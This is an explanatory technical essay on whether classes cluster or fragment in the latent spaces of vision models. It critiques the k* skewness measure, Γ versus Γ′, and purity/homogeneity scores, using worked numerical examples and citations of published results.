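# Whether concepts cluster or fragment in the latent spaces of vision models, and what this says about generalisation

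## Latent spaces, neighbours and kinds of generalisation

A vision network takes in an image and outputs a label, a caption or some other description of it. In between, it turns the image into long lists of numbers. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per number, which researchers call a latent space. The points for photographs of dogs may lie close together in one region, in several regions far apart, or among the points for wolves. Their arrangement depends on the network, the class and the layer the numbers come from. Researchers dispute whether this arrangement is related to how the network performs on images unlike its training images, partly because they use the word "generalisation" for different things.

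### From an image to a list of neighbours

Each layer of a network combines the numbers from the layer before it, using weights set during training. In a ResNet18, a small and widely used network, the last layer before the classifier outputs 512 numbers, so each photograph becomes a point in a 512-dimensional space. Some of the experiments in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) use this space.

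The classifier on top is usually simple. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, write it as z = Wx + b, where x is the vector from the last hidden layer, W is a table of weights with one row per class, and b is a list of offsets. The entries of z, called logits, are the scores for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The x-vectors and z-vectors form two latent spaces, and the same images can be arranged quite differently in each.

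Judging whether two images lie close together requires a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared differences between coordinates. City-block distance adds the absolute differences instead, and the maximum norm keeps only the largest of them. Cosine distance, 1 − x·y/(‖x‖‖y‖), ignores the vectors' lengths and compares only their directions. The choice of measure can change which images count as close. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), describes a problem that all of these measures share to some degree, which is that distances between points tend to be nearly equal in high dimensions.

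One way round this is to keep the order of the distances and discard their size. An image's neighbour list ranks all the other images from nearest to farthest. The list has the same form whether the space has 50 dimensions or 5,000, so it can be used to compare networks of different widths. *k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023) bases its method on neighbour lists for this reason.

Lists of nearest neighbours can show whether a class is compact, split or mixed with another. Suppose the latent space is a line with six cats and six dogs on it. If the cats are at positions 0 to 5 and the dogs at 20 to 25, every cat's five nearest neighbours are the other five cats, so the class is compact. If three cats stay at 0, 1 and 2 and the other three move beyond the dogs to 40, 41 and 42, each cat's list starts with two cats and then turns to dogs, so the class is split. If cats and dogs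 alternate along the line, every cat's nearest neighbour is a dog, so the classes are mixed. The k* value, which is central to the debate, measures how far down an image's list the first image with a different label appears.

A model can classify a class correctly even when the class is split into several pieces. A program that copies the label of the nearest neighbour gets all twelve animals right in the split arrangement and all twelve wrong in the mixed one. Kotyan and colleagues make the same point about real networks, which can be highly accurate whether a class forms one piece or several well-separated ones.

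Clustering depends heavily on the layer. The same researchers passed 80 photographs from each of sixteen everyday classes through a ResNet-50, a deeper relative of the ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At an early layer, the nearest neighbour of nearly every airplane was something other than an airplane. At the logits, the first image of something else appeared, on average, at about place 46 in an airplane's list of neighbours.

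### What a flat picture leaves out

People can't see a space of 512 dimensions, so researchers usually reduce it to two and plot the result. Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas used four standard methods to plot the same ResNet-50 logits for the same photographs. The classes appeared to form tight, well-separated clusters in the t-SNE and UMAP plots, but to lie on top of one another in the PCA and Isomap plots.

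The methods give different results because they preserve different properties of the data. PCA projects the points onto the two directions along which they vary most. Isomap links each point to its nearest neighbours and aims to reproduce distances along those links. t-SNE and UMAP mainly keep neighbours close together, without preserving larger distances. UMAP pulls neighbours together more strongly, which makes its clusters look more compact.

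Groups that overlap in a PCA plot may therefore be separate in directions the plot leaves out. In one example from de Bodt and colleagues, a plot of human genomes, a group overlapped others in the first two directions but separated from them along the third. In another, a collection of encyclopaedia paragraphs, the first two directions captured less than 7% of the variance. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), a survey of published practice, found that PCA is widely used to identify clusters, although it is poorly suited to this.

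t-SNE errs in the other direction, and here there is a proof. The method turns the distances from each point into probabilities, giving a neighbour at distance d a weight of exp(−d²/2σ²) and dividing by the sum of all the weights. It then arranges points in the plane so that a similar set of probabilities comes out. Add the same constant C to every squared distance, and each weight picks up the same factor exp(−C/2σ²), which the division cancels. The plot does not change at all. But the data do: if squared distances were 1 within clusters and 4 between them, the gap between clusters was twice the distance inside them, and after adding 100 to everything it is less than 2% larger. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this to show that a perfectly clustered plot can come from data with clusters as weak as one likes. They built such an impostor for a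 real dataset of 2,638 cells, and its plot was practically indistinguishable from the original.

This problem also affects neighbour lists. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the distances, so the impostor has exactly the same neighbour lists as the original. Ranks avoid the damage flattening causes, but they don't show how wide the gaps are either.

A better plotting method probably would not solve the problem in general. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, asked how many dimensions a map needs to keep neighbours close and non-neighbours far apart. For the overwhelming majority of possible neighbour graphs, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of points, so two or three dimensions are too few for a large dataset. Most possible graphs look nothing like the latent space of a trained network, though,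 and the result for clustered data is milder. Sharper clusters lower the number of dimensions needed if the map may let neighbours and non-neighbours overlap a little, but they do not remove the logarithmic growth if the map must keep them strictly apart.

The plots are still useful. Earlier proofs, which Bergam and colleagues summarise, show that t-SNE does display clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. But clusters in a plot do not establish that the data are clustered. De Bodt and colleagues, who include a creator of UMAP, recommend using the plots for exploration and testing anything seen in them by other means, in the original space. For the ResNet-50, counting neighbours in that space gave results that differed by class, which neither pair of plots suggested. Images of airplanes and elephants were mostly surrounded by others of their own class, while for bicycles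 the nearest image of another class was, on average, about the 12th neighbour.

### Four things that go by one name

Suppose someone trains a network on photographs of cats and dogs. The simplest way to check whether it generalises is to test it on new photographs of cats and dogs from the same source. This measures ordinary test accuracy, which only requires the network to handle new images of the same kind.

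A harder test adds noise to the photographs, or replaces them with sketches, while the right answers stay "cat" and "dog". This is label-preserving shift, also called covariate shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), that leaves the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X), unchanged. Whether an image counts as shifted depends on what was in the training set. ImageNet-C, long the standard test, consists of ImageNet photographs with blur, noise and similar damage. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large collections scraped from the web contain plenty of blurred and noisy pictures, so a high score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the network was trained on similar pictures. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding the image as a mosaic of other images, and found that the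 best models now match or beat the best human observers even on these.

A network can also be tested on classes it was not trained on. The cat-and-dog network's output layer cannot correctly label photographs of horses and cows, but its latent space may still separate the two. The usual test is a linear probe, which means freezing the network, training a linear classifier on its vectors for labelled photographs of horses and cows, and measuring the classifier's accuracy on new photographs of them. Success on this test is transfer under class shift.

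Finally, a network may only have to detect that a horse is neither a cat nor a dog. The detector gives each image a score and compares it with a threshold. Harun and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, and measure error as the share of unfamiliar images that also pass. A detector that rejects every horse and every cow therefore has zero error, even if the latent space jumbles the two together. Detection is thus different from transfer, and a network can be good at one because it is bad at the other. Detection also treats noisy images of cats differently. According to *COOkeD* (2025), a detector should accept them as familiar, since the classifier should be able to label them.

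Papers use "out-of-distribution generalisation" in different senses. In much of the literature it means accuracy on altered images of the training classes, such as noisy cats, whereas Harun and colleagues explicitly use it for generalisation to new classes, such as horses and cows. The distinction matters when judging a network by its ImageNet accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues note that, across many networks, this accuracy predicts accuracy under label-preserving shift very well, but in their own experiments it failed to predict transfer to new classes.

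Zero-shot classification means labelling the images of a dataset without training on any labelled example from it. Networks of the CLIP family, which are trained on images and their captions, turn the image and a short text for each class into vectors, then choose the class whose text vector is closest to the image vector. Kotyan, Chen and Vargas (2024), in *Linking Robustness and Generalization*, distinguish an older usage of the term, in which the categories are unseen, from a newer one, in which only the dataset is unseen. In the newer usage, the training captions may well have mentioned cats many times. A zero-shot score can therefore reflect performance under label-preserving shift, class shift, or a mix of the two that is hard to separate.

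### Attacks and robust accuracy

An adversarial attack changes an image slightly, within a fixed bound, to make the network misclassify it. The true label stays the same, so an attack could count as a label-preserving shift, but unlike random noise, it searches for changes that cause errors. Any result has to be reported with its bound. "L∞ 4/255" means that no colour value in any pixel may change by more than 4 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while an L2 bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change.

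Adversarial training, the most studied defence, includes attacked images in training. Researchers report clean accuracy on untouched images and robust accuracy on attacked ones. They usually measure robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected both figures for the models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.1% clean accuracy and 46.7% robust accuracy at L∞ 4/255. Their clean accuracy is on average 8.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same design. RobustBench also lists models designed to withstand blur and noise, which papers also call "robust" although no attacker is involved.

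### The claim and its rival

Kotyan, Chen and Vargas took the robust models from RobustBench and a large set of CLIP-type models, computed k* values for the images of each class, and summarised how fractured, or split, the classes were. Fracturing tended to be lower in models with higher clean and robust accuracy, and in CLIP-type models with higher zero-shot accuracy. They conclude that concepts (in practice, dataset classes) tend to form better clusters "as a model becomes more general and robust".

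The evidence is a correlation across existing models, which differ in many ways besides their grouping. It also has exceptions. The grouping hardly varied between models on datasets that test scene structure, on the tissue images of Patch Camelyon, on German traffic signs and on two ImageNet variants. No model trained to withstand L∞ or L2 attacks gave each class a clean cluster of its own.

Other studies, however, link tighter class clusters to worse generalisation. Kornblith and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different training objectives. The more an objective separated the classes relative to their spread, the worse the resulting features transferred to other datasets (rank correlation −0.93). Harun and colleagues compared the layers of a single network. Layers that compressed the training classes more tightly, a tendency known as neural collapse, were better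 for detecting unfamiliar images (correlation 0.77) but worse for classifying them (−0.60).

Better grouping goes with better generalisation in one body of work and with worse generalisation in the other. These results don't necessarily contradict each other, because Kotyan, Chen and Vargas measured grouping on the classes of the datasets they were testing, while the other two teams measured it on the classes the network had trained on. A network can group its training classes tightly, such as cats and dogs, and still mix together classes it hasn't trained on, such as horses and cows. The measures also track different properties. If the six cats are spread along the line from 0 to 50 and the dogs are all beyond 200, each cat's five nearest neighbours are still the other cats. By the first measure the class is unbroken, even though it has not been compressed.

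## The k* distribution and its skewness

The claim that better models group concepts better rests on one way of measuring grouping. Kotyan and colleagues reduce each image's neighbour list to one number, the k* value, and describe each class by the skewness of its k* values. A few small examples, simple enough to work out by hand, show that this method gives some arrangements a misleading label.

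### From a neighbour list to a k* value

The raw k* of a cat photograph is the position of the first non-cat image in its list of neighbours, ordered from nearest to farthest. If six cats come before that image, the raw k* is 7. The k* value is the raw k* divided by n, the number of cats in the dataset. The raw k* is 1 if the nearest neighbour is not a cat and n if all the other cats come first, so the k* value lies between 1/n and 1.

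A program that copies the label of the nearest neighbour gets an image right exactly when the image's raw k* is 2 or more, so the program's accuracy is the share of images with a raw k* above 1. A raw k* of 11 means that the ten nearest neighbours all have the same label as the image.

A k* value depends on both the network and the set of test images. Adding dogs to the set can only move the first non-cat up a cat's list or leave it where it is. Images after the first non-cat don't affect the value. Two cats whose lists both begin "cat, cat, dog" have the same k* value, even if one list continues with only cats and the other with only dogs.

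### Skewness and the three labels

The k* values of all the images in a class make up its k* distribution. Kotyan and colleagues plot this distribution and summarise it with its mean μ, its standard deviation σ and its skewness coefficient:

γ = (1/n) · Σ(kᵢ − μ)³ / σ³

Here kᵢ is the k* value of the i-th image. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and magnifies the large ones. If most values are low and a few are far higher, γ is positive. If most are high and a few are far lower, γ is negative. A symmetric distribution has a γ of zero. (The caption of the first figure in the 2023 paper has the signs the wrong way round, but its definitions and tables follow the formula.)

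The paper uses γ to distinguish three patterns. A class with γ above 0.5 is called fractured. The paper argues that when a class is split into several small groups with other classes in between, most images have an image from another class among their nearest neighbours, and none has a high k* value. In a clustered class, with γ below −0.5, most images lie deep inside one group and only those at its edge have low values. In an overlapped class, with γ between the two thresholds, some images lie in a region shared with another class and others lie deep inside their own, which makes the distribution nearly flat. In the logits of the ResNet-50, airplanes had a γ of −0.84 (clustered), cars −0.17 (overlapped) and bicycles 2.60 (fractured).

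Kotyan and colleagues chose the thresholds of ±0.5 without a theoretical basis, because they observed that this range represented overlapped classes best. For 50 values drawn independently from a flat distribution, the standard error of γ is about 0.2, so a flat class will rarely get the wrong label. But sampling noise could easily move a class whose true γ is 0.4 or 0.6 across the 0.5 threshold.

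### A worked example on a line

Suppose class A has four images, at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and class B starts at 4.5 and continues upwards. For the images at 0, 1 and 2, the other three A images are all closer than any B image. Their raw k* is therefore 4, and dividing by 4 gives a k* value of 1. For the image at 3, the nearest neighbour is the image at 2, at distance 1, and the next is the B image at 4.5, at distance 1.5. Its raw k* is therefore 2, and its k* value is 0.5.

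The mean of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 is 0.875. Three values lie 0.125 above it and one lies 0.375 below. The average squared deviation is 0.0469 and the average cubed deviation is −0.0117, so γ = −0.0117 / 0.0469^1.5 ≈ −1.15, and the class is clustered.

If one B image is added at 1.5, in the middle of class A, it becomes the nearest neighbour of the images at 1 and 2, and the second neighbour of those at 0 and 3. The values are then 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. They are symmetric about their mean, so γ is 0 and the label is "overlapped", even though B now splits A into two pieces. The table continues the example in both directions.

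| Positions of class B | k* values of class A | Mean | γ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and above | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | undefined | none |
| 4.5 and above | 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.88 | −1.15 | clustered |
| 4.5 and above, and 1.5 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | overlapped |
| 4.5 and above, 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.15 | fractured |
| 4.5 and above, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | undefined | none |

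In the three middle rows, γ behaves as intended, rising as B intrudes further. It is undefined in the first and last rows, because the k* values within a class are all identical when the class is perfectly separate or perfectly mixed. σ is then zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. The mean falls steadily from the first row to the last.

### Splits that the labels miss

Multiplying every k* value in a class by the same positive number leaves γ unchanged. γ therefore measures only the shape of the distribution, not how high the values are, and this matters in the case the measure should detect.

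A class of 100 images might form two tight groups of 50, with another class between them. An image deep inside one group has the other 49 images in that group as its nearest neighbours. Its 50th neighbour is from another class, so its k* value is 50/100, or 0.5. If ten images at the edges have a value of 0.2 and the other 90 have 0.5, the few low values make the skewness γ negative, at −2.67. A single compact group with 90 values of 1 and ten of 0.4 has the same γ, so both classes count as clustered.

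A class that splits cleanly into two islands never gets the label "fractured", even if the islands differ in size. If the larger island holds a share f of the class and there are no edge effects, its images have the value f and the others have 1 − f. The higher value is always the more common one, so γ, which equals −(2f − 1)/√(f(1 − f)), is never positive. The class is labelled clustered if the larger island holds more than about 62% of the images and overlapped if the split is more even, except at exactly half and half, where γ is undefined.

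γ is positive only when a minority of images have much higher k* values than the rest. This can happen when a class splits into one large group and many small ones, or when it is thoroughly mixed with other classes. The next table gives some cases for a class of 100 images. Where the class forms more than one group, images from other classes lie between the groups.

| Arrangement | k* values | Mean | γ | Label |
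|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group, ten images at its edge | 90 at 1, 10 at 0.4 | 0.94 | −2.67 | clustered |
| Two groups of 50, ten images at the edges | 90 at 0.5, 10 at 0.2 | 0.47 | −2.67 | clustered |
| Groups of 80 and 20 | 80 at 0.8, 20 at 0.2 | 0.68 | −1.50 | clustered |
| Groups of 60 and 40 | 60 at 0.6, 40 at 0.4 | 0.52 | −0.41 | overlapped |
| One group of 30, seven groups of 10 | 30 at 0.3, 70 at 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.87 | fractured |
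| Random mixture with one other class | mostly 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.02 | about 2.1 | fractured |

Published figures show the same insensitivity in a milder form. Among photographs from sixteen everyday classes, bicycles in the network EfficientNet-B0 had a mean k* of 0.44 and a γ of −0.53, which counts as clustered. Cars in another network, ViT, had a mean k* of 0.52 and a γ of −0.44, which counts as overlapped. The "overlapped" cars therefore had purer neighbourhoods, on average, than the "clustered" bicycles.

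A class can also be split in a way that no statistic based on k* detects. Suppose a network puts airplanes in the sky in one region and airplanes on runways in another, with nothing in between. If every airplane is still closer to all the other airplanes than to any image of another class, every value is 1, just as in a single tight group. The gap does no harm to a program that copies labels from neighbours, but someone using k* to check whether the network keeps a concept in one place would get the wrong answer.

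Reporting the mean and standard deviation alongside the skewness γ removes much of the ambiguity. If samples from other classes separate a class into m equal clusters, no k* value can exceed 1/m, so a mean of 0.47 rules out a compact class. A mean near 0.5 could come from two pure clusters or from a flat distribution between 0 and 1, but the standard deviation is close to zero in the first case and about 0.29 in the second. Kotyan and colleagues reported all three numbers for individual classes in their 2023 paper, while their 2024 comparison of robust and CLIP-type models relies on skewness.

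### What a single stray image can do

Because k* stops at the first stranger, a few misplaced images can change the label of a large class. Suppose s strays from another class fall at random inside the region that a class occupies. The place of any one stray in an image's list is then equally likely to be anywhere from first to last, and k* is the smallest of s such places. If the class is large, the skewness of the resulting distribution is

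2(s − 1)√(s + 2) / ((s + 3)√s)

With one stray, γ is 0, so the class is overlapped. With two it is 0.57, which is past the threshold for "fractured", and with ten it is 1.52. These figures describe the average over many random placements, and in any one dataset γ would depend on where the strays fell. The number of images in the class has almost no effect, so two strays among 5,000 images change γ in much the same way as two among 50. Strays can also come from labelling errors rather than the network, as when someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog" and it becomes a stray among the cats.

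A class can therefore appear more fractured simply because the test set is larger. Suppose a network puts one stray image from another class in a region for every 100 images that belong there. A class of 50 images will usually have no stray or one, and will look clustered or overlapped. A class of 1,000 will have about ten and look fractured, although the network and its error rate are the same. Dividing by the class size does not correct for this, because the first stray in the larger class still tends to be around the hundredth neighbour, which gives a k* value of only 0.1.

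### The chance level

To judge whether a γ of 3 is high, we need to know what γ would be if the network had learned nothing about the classes. If c classes of equal size were mixed at random, each neighbour of a point would have a different label from that point with probability p = 1 − 1/c, roughly independently of the other neighbours. The raw k* is the number of neighbours checked up to and including the first one with a different label, so it would follow a geometric distribution. The skewness of that distribution is (2 − p)/√(1 − p), which simplifies to (c + 1)/√c. Dividing k* by the class size does not change its skewness.

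The chance level is about 2.1 for two classes, about 3.5 for ten and 4.25 for sixteen. It grows roughly with the square root of the number of classes.

Complete mixing always counts as "fractured", since even the lowest of these values is far above 0.5. The label "overlapped" covers only partial mixing, where part of the class is still surrounded by many images of the same class. A high γ therefore does not establish that a class consists of separate groups, because the class could equally be one diffuse cloud with images from other classes throughout. It is safer to read "fractured" as meaning that most images have an image from another class nearby.

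The other consequence is that γ values from datasets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable. A γ of 3 is worse than chance for two classes and better than chance for ten. This affects some published comparisons. Kotyan and colleagues also measured γ in two networks that recognise spoken commands. It averaged −1.65 and −3.44, compared with 4.21 for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They conclude that the classes of such models are less fractured than those of image classifiers. But the speech dataset has 36 classes and ImageNet has 1,000. This may account for part of the difference, but the figures do not show how much.

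Comparisons between sets of photographs have the same problem. In a set of 1,280 photographs from sixteen classes, two of the six everyday classes examined were fractured in the ResNet-50's logits. In a set of 50,000 ImageNet photographs from 1,000 classes, 935 classes were fractured in the same layer. The two sets contain different classes, but an image in the larger set also has many more other classes from which its near neighbours could come.

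The mean also has a chance level, and it is easier to use. With c classes mixed at random, the first neighbour from another class comes on average at place c/(c − 1), which is 2 for two classes and almost exactly 1 for a thousand. In the ResNet-50's logits, the mean k* over all ImageNet classes was 0.12, which with 50 images per class puts that neighbour at about place 6. The network therefore groups most classes far better than chance, even though they count as fractured by γ.

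### The ceiling and a discrepancy

The formula for chance cannot hold for ImageNet itself. With 1,000 classes it gives a skewness of almost 32, and no class of 50 images can have a γ that high. Skewness is largest when all values but one are equal and the remaining one is higher. Since shifting and rescaling do not matter, set n − 1 values to 0 and one to 1. The mean is 1/n, the variance (1/n)(1 − 1/n), and the third moment (1/n)(1 − 1/n)(1 − 2/n). Dividing gives the ceiling:

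γmax = (n − 2)/√(n − 1)

The maximum skewness is 6.86 for a class of 50 images and 8.78 for a class of 80. The minimum is the negative of the maximum, and a class reaches it when one image has a lower k* value than the others and the others all have the same value.

If 1,000 classes of 50 images each were mixed at random, an image's nearest neighbour would share its label about one time in a thousand. In roughly 95% of classes, every raw k* would be 1, so γ would be undefined. In most of the others, one or two images would have a classmate as nearest neighbour. One such image gives a γ of 6.86, the maximum, and two with equal k* give 4.69. On ImageNet, there is therefore no single chance-level γ to compare a network with.

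γ behaves just as oddly near its minimum. If five of 50 images lie at the edge of an otherwise perfect group and share the same lower k* value, γ is −2.67. With two such images it is −4.69, with one −6.86, and with none it is undefined. Differences between strongly negative values of γ therefore reflect just one or two images, which weigh heavily in any average that includes those values.

Some of the published values exceed the ceiling. At an early layer of the ResNet-50, Kotyan and colleagues give a γ of 8.89 for bicycles and cars, with 80 photographs each. For ImageNet, with 50 photographs per class, they give an average of 7.00 over all 1,000 classes at the same layer. Rounding cannot explain this, least of all for an average. The two figures match the ceilings for 82 and 52 values (80/√81 = 8.89 and 50/√51 = 7.00), as if each calculation had included two more values than there were photographs,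 though the cause is unclear.

The excess is small, and the early layers would count as thoroughly fractured anyway. Still, the formula cannot give exactly these figures, and it is uncertain how far the same problem affects other published values. An error is most likely to change how a class is categorised if its value is close to a threshold.

### Scoring a whole latent space

γ describes one class at a time. To rank entire models, Kotyan and colleagues introduced two summary scores in their 2024 paper. Γ, the "true" skewness coefficient, is the skewness of the pooled k* values of all images in all classes. Γ′, the "approximate" coefficient, is the average of γ across classes. The paper's main charts, including those behind the claim that grouping improves with accuracy and robustness, use Γ′.

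The paper acknowledges that skewness does not average neatly and that Γ′ is an approximation, which assumes that the classes' γ values are independent and vary little. It adds that, if the γ values stay independent, the law of large numbers and the central limit theorem ensure that Γ′ converges to Γ as the number of classes grows.

This does not follow. The law of large numbers says that the average of many independent γ values settles at their expected value, which is the typical skewness within a class. The central limit theorem describes how the average scatters around that value. Neither theorem connects it to the skewness of the pooled collection, which also depends on differences between classes. If class i has mean μᵢ, standard deviation σᵢ and skewness γᵢ, all classes are the same size, and μ is the overall mean, the third moment of the pooled values is the average over classes of

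γᵢσᵢ³ + 3σᵢ²(μᵢ − μ) + (μᵢ − μ)³

Only the first term involves the skewness within classes. The other two come from some classes having higher k* values than others, and adding classes does not shrink them. Similarly, incomes could be spread symmetrically within every country and still be very skewed across the world.

Suppose that in nine-tenths of the classes, half the images have a k* value of 0.05 and half 0.15, while in the remaining tenth, half have 0.85 and half 0.95. The distribution within each class is symmetric, so every γ is 0 and Γ′ is 0. The pooled values are mostly low with a tail of high ones, and Γ is 2.5. It stays at 2.5 however many classes there are, even if the classes are independent. By the usual thresholds, this latent space is overlapped according to Γ′ but fractured according to Γ.

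Real latent spaces have a similar shape. In the ResNet-50's logits, the mean k* was 0.10 for the 935 fractured ImageNet classes and 0.61 for the nine clustered ones. A minority of well-grouped classes pushes the pooled skewness up, which probably explains why Kotyan and colleagues found Γ′ consistently lower than Γ. They attribute the gap to high variation in γ between classes. The table shows their averages for models from the RobustBench leaderboard, tested on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of very small photographs with 10 and 100 classes.

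| Dataset and what the models withstand | Γ | Γ′ | Gap | Fractured classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, blur and noise | 2.15 | 1.76 | 0.39 | 4.05 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 attacks | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 5.63 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 8.55 of 10 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ attacks | 3.70 | 1.99 | 1.71 | 94.28 of 100 |
| ImageNet, blur and noise | 2.31 | 1.14 | 1.17 | 756.83 of 1,000 |
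| ImageNet, L∞ attacks | 2.59 | 1.21 | 1.38 | 760.10 of 1,000 |

If Γ′ converged to Γ as the number of classes grew, the gap between them should be smallest on ImageNet. For models that withstand L∞ attacks, the gap is 0.34 with ten classes, 1.71 with a hundred and 1.38 with a thousand. For models that withstand blur and noise, the gap is three times as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, and Γ on ImageNet is still about twice Γ′. The datasets and models differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled test, but it doesn't support the claim of convergence.

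Γ′ can still be useful as a description of the average class, though it is not an estimate of Γ and a few classes with extreme γ values can dominate it. On CIFAR-10, the models that withstand blur and noise have the highest Γ′ of the three groups and the fewest fractured classes, while those that withstand L∞ attacks have the lowest Γ′ and the most fractured classes. The average and the count therefore give different answers about which of these groups fractures CIFAR-10 the most, which can happen without either being wrong. The paper's text, however, reverses its own counts, saying that the L∞ models have the fewest fractured classes and the blur-and-noise models have the most.

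### Distance, layer and accuracy

To see how much the choice of distance matters, Kotyan and colleagues computed the k* distributions of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in the ResNet-50's logits with four distances. City-block distance gave 949 fractured classes, Euclidean distance 935, cosine distance 915 and the maximum norm 901. The average γ stayed between 3.83 and 4.35, so the overall result is the same with all four.

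Results for individual classes are less stable. In the smaller set of photographs, bicycles were classed as fractured with all four distances, but their γ ranged from 0.74 with the maximum norm to 2.99 with city-block distance. On ImageNet, the number of clustered classes rose from 9 with Euclidean distance to 17 with the maximum norm. These totals may also leave out changes that cancel out, such as one class becoming fractured while another stops being fractured.

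The choice of layer affects the number of fractured classes more than the choice of distance does. At the layer that feeds the classifier, one step before the logits, 837 classes were fractured, compared with 935 at the logits. This difference of 98 classes is larger than the difference of 48 between the most and least favourable distances. Only the classifier's linear formula separates the two layers, but it reorders the neighbours of many images. A comparison between two models therefore needs to use the same distance, kind of layer and images.

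Even with all of these fixed, k* does not measure accuracy. Among the models that Kotyan and colleagues tested, the more accurate ones tend to have a higher mean k*, but individual classes can depart from this trend. The ResNet-50 labelled 78 of the 80 bicycles correctly but only 75 of the 80 cars, although the bicycles were fractured and the cars overlapped. The calculation uses the images' positions and true labels but not the network's answers, so a whole class can move to the wrong part of the latent space and stay together while the network gets every image wrong. This happened to five classes when the researchers altered the ImageNet photographs with an adversarial attack of size 2/255. The classes still counted as clustered, although the network's accuracy on them was zero.

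## Other measures of splitting and mixing

The skewness of k* values can label a class "fractured" whether it splits into pure pieces or mixes with other classes, although these are different faults. Several other measures respond mainly to one of them, but their results often depend on a setting the researcher must choose.

Ten animals on a line, six cats and four dogs, are enough to compare these measures. Take three arrangements:

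- **Compact:** cats at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5; dogs at 20, 21, 22 and 23.
- **Split:** cats at 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21; dogs at 5, 6, 15 and 16.
- **Mixed:** cats at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 9; dogs at 1, 3, 5 and 7.

The cats' k* values are all 1 in the compact arrangement and all 0.33 in the split one, so the skewness is undefined in both and only the mean distinguishes them.

### Purity and homogeneity

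Athreya and Rosen (2025), in *HOLE*, use a pair of scores that compare the classes with clusters found without the labels. Let Cₖ be the points in cluster k, Tⱼ the points in class j, and N the number of points. Then

purity = (1/N) · Σₖ maxⱼ |Cₖ ∩ Tⱼ|

homogeneity = (1/N) · Σⱼ maxₖ |Tⱼ ∩ Cₖ|

Purity is the fraction of points that belong to the most common class in their cluster, so it is low when clusters mix classes. Homogeneity is the fraction of points that lie in the cluster containing the most members of their class, so it is low when classes spread over several clusters. The name "homogeneity" is confusing because in standard clustering terminology a "homogeneous" cluster contains a single class. Athreya and Rosen also use the word in that sense in their list of analysis tasks.

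The clusters here are connected components. For a chosen distance ε, two points are linked if they are at most ε apart, and they belong to the same component if a chain of links joins them. At ε = 0 each distinct point is its own component, and as ε grows the components merge until only one remains. Persistent homology, the technique behind HOLE, records the distance at which each component merges into another. Components that survive over a long range of distances count as real structure, and short-lived ones count as noise. Athreya and Rosen acknowledge that for components alone this gives essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, a much older method.

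In the split arrangement, the process has three stages.

| Distance ε | Components | Purity | Homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | ten single animals | 1 | 0.2 |
| from 1 to just under 4 | five pairs | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 and above | one group of ten | 0.6 | 1 |

The middle row describes the arrangement correctly. Every pair contains only one kind of animal, so purity is 1. But each pair holds only two of the six cats or two of the four dogs, so homogeneity is (2 + 2)/10. In the compact arrangement, both scores are 1 at every distance from 1 to just under 15.

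Because the method links images in chains, it is sensitive to a few odd images. For example, two ambiguous animals at 10 and 15 would cause the compact cat and dog clusters to merge at a distance of 5 instead of 15.

### Tiny clusters are always pure

At the start of the process, each point is its own cluster, so purity is 1 whatever the network has learned. Athreya and Rosen prove that as the scale ε grows, purity never rises and homogeneity never falls, so neither score means much without its scale. They choose the scale that maximises 0.7 × purity + 0.3 × homogeneity, using the weights that worked best in their experiments.

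For the split arrangement, this rule selects the five pairs, which score 0.82, against 0.76 for single animals and 0.72 for one large group. In the mixed arrangement, all neighbouring animals are one step apart, so the only choices are ten single animals (0.76) and one group of ten (0.72). The rule selects the single animals, with a purity of 1 and a homogeneity of 0.2, and so wrongly identifies thorough mixing as extreme splitting. The same error occurs beyond this example, because with these weights single points score higher than one large group for any number of equally large classes.

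A similar problem may affect the published figures. Athreya and Rosen analysed a vision transformer (ViT), a common alternative to networks like ResNet, on 200 test images from the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In the first layer, purity was 1.00 and homogeneity 0.05, with 199 clusters. In the last layer, purity was 0.96 and homogeneity 0.87, with 33 clusters. All but two images were therefore alone in their clusters in the first layer, and 0.05 is the lowest homogeneity possible here. The early classes were scattered across many small components, as Athreya and Rosen say, but these figures cannot show whether the classes were split or mixed. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to their finding that corrupted images make classes shatter rather than mix.

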